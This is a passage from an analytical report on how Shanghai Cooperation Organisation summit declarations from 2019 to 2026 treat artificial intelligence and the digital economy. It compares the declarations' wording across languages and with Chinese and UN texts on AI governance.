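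### Do the programmes lead to joint projects?

Critics of the SCO often complain that its programmes seldom lead to joint projects. Khakimov describes a related criticism, that the organisation is "amorphous" and that some members need technology the others cannot supply. He replies that the members' economies complement each other and points to growing trade, such as a 24 per cent rise in Uzbekistan's trade with SCO countries in 2021. But trade can grow without any SCO programme, so these figures do not show that the programmes lead to joint projects.

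The communiqués support the critics' view that work is slow. In November 2020, for example, the prime ministers said that the members should discuss India's proposal for a working group on start-ups and innovation. A year later they wanted to speed up its creation, and in September 2022 the leaders resolved to establish it. In October 2023 the prime ministers noted that it had been created, almost three years after they had called for the discussion.

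The e-commerce group already existed, but in 2021 the prime ministers wanted it to resume work, and in 2023 they instructed officials to make it more active. In 2019 Li had promoted a technology transfer centre planned for Qingdao, but two years later it was still something to "establish".

Funding is a more basic difficulty. The prime ministers were still consulting about the development bank and fund in 2023. In the 2022 digital economy programme, the parties could promise only to support the SCO's interbank consortium in finding a way to finance projects. The AI programme relies on the same kind of future arrangement, or on members willing to pay for particular projects themselves.

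The members have been quicker to produce documents. In November 2019 the prime ministers told ministries to draft a concept for developing remote and rural areas in the digital age, and the leaders adopted one a year later. The members have also held start-up forums, meetings of young scientists and an e-commerce workshop. The AI programme explicitly includes conferences and exchanges of experience, but it also includes joint research and production, which are much more substantial. The prime ministers named no joint AI project in their communiqués of 2022 and 2023.

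Oleg Kopylov, a deputy secretary-general of the SCO, described AI as one of the organisation's fastest-growing areas of cooperation (China Daily (2025)). At Bishkek in 2026, the leaders adopted a concept for regional data centres, computing capacity and the AI industry, according to CADE's *SCO expands cooperation on AI, computing and information security* (2026). The computing capacity would address access to hardware, which the ministries had listed in 2022. But the concept is still a plan, and the members have yet to show that they will build and pay for the centres together.

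The Chinese centre is better evidence against the critics because it is an institution with staff. It also fits the AI programme's rule that interested members arrange projects among themselves, although China may have created it without reference to the programme. If the centre becomes the main place for joint work on AI, China's willingness to set it up will have contributed more than the programme that all eight members signed.

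## New Delhi 2023 and Astana 2024: from digital transformation to a paragraph on AI

India took over the chairmanship after the Samarkand summit, and the leaders met by video link on 4 July 2023. They adopted a declaration and a separate statement on digital transformation, meaning the use of digital technology across government, business and public services. Neither text mentions AI in its English version, although ministries from all eight members had signed the AI programme in September 2022. The declaration adopted at Astana on 4 July 2024 does include a paragraph on AI, which is 49 words long in English.

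### New Delhi: digital services for citizens

In the SCO's *Cooperation in Digital Transformation*, the leaders described digital transformation as a driver of growth and noted that the pandemic had accelerated it. Their main points were:

- continued work on affordable digital infrastructure and on interoperability (the ability of different systems to work together);
- "proactive, customized and predictable" public services, with less paperwork and with online platforms through which citizens could take part in state programmes;
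- digital payments and other digital tools in finance, with members sharing good practice;
- the use of data to assess people's social and economic needs, with robust protection for the data;
- digital literacy and skills for all citizens.

Most of this is work for each government to do at home. The leaders did not set up a joint project, working group or fund, and the only earlier document they cited was the UN's 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development. They went less far on AI than in their 2020 statement on the digital economy, in which they agreed to study cooperation. The passage on data comes closest to cooperation on AI, since governments might well use AI for that kind of analysis.

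The SCO's *New Delhi Declaration of the Council of Heads of State* (2023) adds little. The leaders repeated their concern from Samarkand about a growing "technological and digital divide" in the world economy. They named the digital economy once, first in a list of priority areas for cooperation. But the list appears in a sentence about carrying out joint programmes, including the SCO's economic strategy for 2030, which only "interested" members had adopted. In the section on security, the leaders opposed the militarisation of ICT and welcomed work on a UN convention against its criminal use.

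India's influence on the statement is plausible but hard to prove. India runs large national systems for digital identity and instant payments, and the passages on payments and online public services fit that experience well. India also chaired the G20 in 2023, and that September the G20 leaders welcomed a framework for "digital public infrastructure", meaning shared systems, such as identity and payments, that other services can build on. The SCO leaders did not use that term in July, and they praised India's chairmanship in general terms without crediting India with the statement.

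The lack of any mention of AI in the New Delhi statement seems odd, because ChatGPT had been public for seven months. But it does not show that India kept the subject out. India had signed the SCO's AI programme, and the G20 declaration it negotiated two months later has a paragraph on AI. The statement may have been about something else, but the New Delhi texts do not explain why AI was left out.

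### The paragraph at Astana

In the SCO's *Astana Declaration of the Council of Heads of State* (2024), the member states "attach great importance" to developing and applying AI. They also say they are ready to work together to prevent the associated risks, in order to keep improving the "safety, accountability, reliability, trust and fairness" of AI technologies for the benefit of humanity.

The leaders did not identify any of the risks, so a member worried about disinformation, one worried about job losses, and one that thought the risks were small could all accept the sentence. The leaders also tied risk prevention to improving the technology rather than restricting its use, so nothing in the paragraph would require a member to stop or delay an AI project.

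"Noted their readiness" is weak wording even for this declaration. Just before the AI paragraph, the leaders wrote that members "will implement" joint research and innovation projects. They also decided to establish regular meetings of the heads of antimonopoly agencies and a working group on climate change. For AI, they created no body, set no deadline and gave no ministry a task.

They did not mention the 2022 AI programme either, although they cited a transport concept and a currency roadmap also dated Samarkand, 16 September 2022. A reader who knew only the declaration would think the readiness to cooperate on AI was new.

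The declaration's paragraph on AI comes between one on science and one on the creative economy. The passages on information security come much earlier, and those on the digital economy are in the economic part. This placement fits the members' earlier treatment of AI as a science subject. In *Speech by the President of the Republic of Kazakhstan Kassym-Jomart Tokayev*, President Tokayev, who chaired the summit, mentioned AI once, as a reason to give priority to cyber security, but none of the declaration's security passages refers to it.

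### Russian, Chinese and English

The SCO's Russian text of the paragraph is a single sentence that mentions the importance of AI in a subordinate clause. Its main statement is the readiness to work on preventing risks. The SCO's English translation splits the text into two sentences, which makes the importance of AI a separate statement. TASS's *SCO countries to work on preventing AI risks* keeps the Russian structure and uses "trustworthiness" where the SCO's English has "trust". "Trustworthiness" is the better word because the sentence is about qualities of the technology, and trust is something people have.

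"Safety" is also a translator's choice. Both the Russian безопасность and the Chinese 安全 can mean safety or security, so the members may have been thinking of accidents, attacks or both.

The differences between the Russian and Chinese texts matter more. The Russian text uses подотчётность ("accountability") where the SCO's Chinese text uses 可控性 ("controllability"). Accountability means that someone has to answer for what an AI system does, while controllability means that someone can direct or stop it. A system could have either without the other, since a company might be liable for a program it cannot reliably control, and a government might fully control a program without answering to anyone for its use.

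The Chinese text also has a clause, missing from the Russian, in which the members say they are willing to cooperate "in this field". Their declared readiness covers only work on risks in the Russian text, but AI generally in the Chinese, with risk prevention as one part.

### The digital economy at Astana

The leaders wrote at greater length and more specifically about the digital economy than about AI. On e-commerce, they wanted members to exchange experience on protecting consumers and settling disputes online. They also wanted to narrow the gap in digital development, partly by "aligning" national programmes for the digital economy. They did not specify what aligning would involve, which could range from comparing plans to adopting compatible rules.

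Of the English declarations from 2018 onwards, this is the first to use the term "digital public infrastructure". The leaders presented it as a way to achieve digital financial inclusion (bringing people into the financial system through digital services). They also encouraged innovative payment systems, financial literacy and consumer protection. This passage is close to the New Delhi statement, and India is the most likely source because it promoted the term at the G20. The Russian text has the full term, but the Chinese refers only to building "digital infrastructure" (数字基础设施), which could equally cover cables and data centres.

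China's own proposal in the declaration was an SCO digital education alliance. Xi (2024) proposed it in *Joining Hands to Build a More Beautiful Home* and offered at least 1,000 training opportunities in digital technology over three years. In the English version of the declaration, the leaders "welcomed" the alliance, but in both official languages they only noted it, so the English overstates their support.

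### Wording shared with Chinese and UN texts

The Astana paragraph on AI resembles several documents from the preceding year, most closely the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's October 2023 proposal for international principles on AI. China's published text of the Initiative calls on countries to "jointly" guard against risks (共同做好风险防范) and "continuously improve" the safety, reliability, controllability and fairness of AI technologies (不断提升人工智能技术的…). Both phrases appear word for word in the Astana paragraph, in the same order.

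The formula is older than the Initiative. In August 2023, Xi told the BRICS summit that its members had agreed to develop governance frameworks to make AI "more secure, reliable, controllable and equitable", according to Xinhua's *Xi says BRICS countries agree to launch AI study group* (2023). The formula also appears in the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), published the day after the Astana summit.

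| Text | Date | Qualities of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Xi at the BRICS summit | August 2023 | secure, reliable, controllable, equitable |
| Global AI Governance Initiative | October 2023 | safety, reliability, controllability, fairness |
| Astana Declaration, Russian | July 2024 | safety, accountability, reliability, trustworthiness, fairness |
| Astana Declaration, Chinese | July 2024 | safety, controllability, reliability, trustworthiness, fairness |
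| Shanghai Declaration | July 2024 | safety, reliability, controllability, fairness |

Single words such as "safety" and "fairness" prove very little, because nearly every statement of AI principles contains them. Accountability, for example, is among the principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019. The longer Chinese phrases are better evidence. The Russian text has the same sequence of ideas: work together on preventing risks, then continuously improve a list of qualities. The resemblance therefore probably arose during drafting, with the Initiative or another Chinese text in the same style as a model. The exact match in the Chinese wording, and perhaps also "controllability", might still come from a translator who used a familiar Chinese formula when working from an agreed Russian text.

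If the drafters did use the Initiative, they took only its mildest part. The Astana paragraph omits China's proposals to test AI systems and grade them by risk, keep AI under human control, and prevent terrorists and criminal groups from misusing it. It also omits China's opposition to "technological monopolies" and to unilateral measures that obstruct other countries' AI development, and China's support for discussing an international AI governance body within the UN.

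The link with the UN is looser. The General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in the months before the summit. The United States led the first, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. The draft of 11 March lists only Uzbekistan as a sponsor among the countries that were SCO members at the time. The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote later in March 2024, so no SCO member blocked it. China led the second, on building countries' capacity to develop and use AI, which the Assembly adopted on 1 July, three days before the summit.

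The Astana paragraph shares general terms such as safety and trustworthiness with the first resolution, but the leaders did not cite either resolution or mention the UN's role in AI. Timing may explain why they did not cite the second, since officials had been preparing the declaration for weeks. The omission is still noticeable because elsewhere in the declaration the leaders gave the UN a "key role" in countering threats in the information space. Their wording on AI is also far milder than that of the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, who attended the summit. According to UN News, he told the summit that the negative effects of the AI boom were one of two existential threats to the world, alongside climate change.

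### Who proposed it?

China is the obvious candidate for the source of the AI paragraph, given its vocabulary and Xi's call for AI cooperation at the 2020 summit. Kazakhstan, as chair, is another. Neither government's speeches at Astana show who proposed it. Tokayev took credit for the SCO initiative on world unity and promoted several economic proposals, but did not claim the AI paragraph. Xi did not mention AI at the wider "SCO Plus" meeting, where he made his offers on digital education.

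The declaration doesn't show which country proposed the AI paragraph either. The leaders named the country behind many proposals, including Kazakhstan's investment fund and Iran's proposed SCO police body, but they presented the AI paragraph as the common position of the member states. China may have proposed it, or another member may have proposed it in language that Beijing was sure to accept.

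### Tianjin 2025: a statement without India

China chaired the next summit, in Tianjin, where the leaders adopted a separate statement on international cooperation in AI on 1 September 2025. It runs to more than 400 words in English translation and has seven points for action. According to the SCO's Russian text, the members intend to:

- support the UN's central role in decisions on AI, taking account of national priorities and rules;
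- welcome AI initiatives by members, including a plan for capacity-building and Russia's AI Journey conference;
- strengthen cooperation on AI infrastructure and link projects in the field;
- train specialists and exchange research results and teaching materials;
- promote investment in AI, including through the SCO's Interbank Consortium;
- develop a dialogue on AI and better coordinate strategies, regulations and technical standards;
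- keep a balance between development and security in international AI regulation.

This is far more specific than Astana. Coordinating regulations and standards, in particular, could eventually affect what companies are allowed to sell. But it still includes no deadline or sum of money, and participation is voluntary for the points on AI applications and on resources for investment projects. The leaders mentioned risks in the preamble and committed themselves to safe and responsible development, but they did not specify the risks.

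The references to the UN are also new. The leaders welcomed China's capacity-building resolution of July 2024 and a later one on AI and sustainable development in Central Asia. They did not mention the American-led resolution of March 2024.

As with the 2020 statement on information security, the title names the whole Council of Heads of State, but the opening lists only nine countries, and India is not among them. India may have disliked the endorsement of Chinese initiatives, as it does with the Belt and Road, but the statement contains no explanation. The SCO's separate Tianjin statement on the digital economy opens in the name of the members' leaders without listing countries.

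India accepted the Tianjin Declaration, which also has passages on AI. In the translation by Geopolitechs, the leaders asserted every country's equal right to develop and use AI and endorsed "putting people first" and "AI for good". All three ideas are in China's 2023 Initiative. The declaration lists seven qualities, adding transparency and inclusiveness to the five in the Chinese text from Astana. Like that text, it has "controllability" where the 2024 Russian text has "accountability". The case for Chinese influence is therefore stronger for Tianjin than for Astana. The leaders also took note of proposals for an SCO mechanism for AI cooperation and an AI centre in Dushanbe but did not approve either.

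The Russian text describes members developing a mechanism for dialogue between partners (механизм партнёрского диалога) on AI. Geopolitechs' translation, "dialogue partner mechanism", can also mislead, because "dialogue partner" is the SCO's term for a country with a formal link to the organisation short of membership. The translation makes this look like a plan to bring in outsiders.

### Bishkek 2026: AI as a security matter

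The leaders approved 28 documents in Bishkek on 1 September 2026, according to the SCO's *The 26th Meeting of the Council of Heads of State* (2026). In their declaration, they moved AI from near the passages on science to the security passages, directly after those on information security and terrorist use of the internet. They called for safe and responsible use of AI and ruled out its misuse to deliberately harm people's lives or health, or to damage states' sovereignty, security and territorial integrity (the SCO's Chinese text).

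Here the leaders described a risk, which they had not done at Astana. The risk is that someone deliberately uses AI against people or a state. The passage does not cover accidents or systems that behave dangerously without anyone intending it. The reference to harming sovereignty is open to interpretation, because a government could apply it to a foreign cyberattack or to political content it dislikes.

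The leaders also stressed the importance of signing a memorandum of understanding on AI, which the members signed at the summit, according to CADE. The Chinese declaration mentions AI in only one passage and never uses the term "digital economy" (数字经济). The leaders still wrote about e-commerce, digital technology in transport and support for start-ups, and they covered AI infrastructure in a separate concept on data centres and computing capacity.

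Members continued to treat AI as an economic subject in their own speeches. Xi (2026), in *Full text of Chinese President Xi Jinping's speech at 26th Meeting*, grouped it with the digital economy and green industry as an emerging area for cooperation. The President of Uzbekistan wanted the SCO to be among the first partners of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Xi had proposed. Uzbekistan also suggested a shared multilingual body of data, Kazakhstan suggested a regional network of AI centres, and Pakistan, the incoming chair, suggested a framework for "sovereign" AI infrastructure and governance. China announced a centre for AI applications with SCO countries and 100 technology cooperation projects over three years. In CADE's account of these proposals, only China's includes a number of projects or a timetable.
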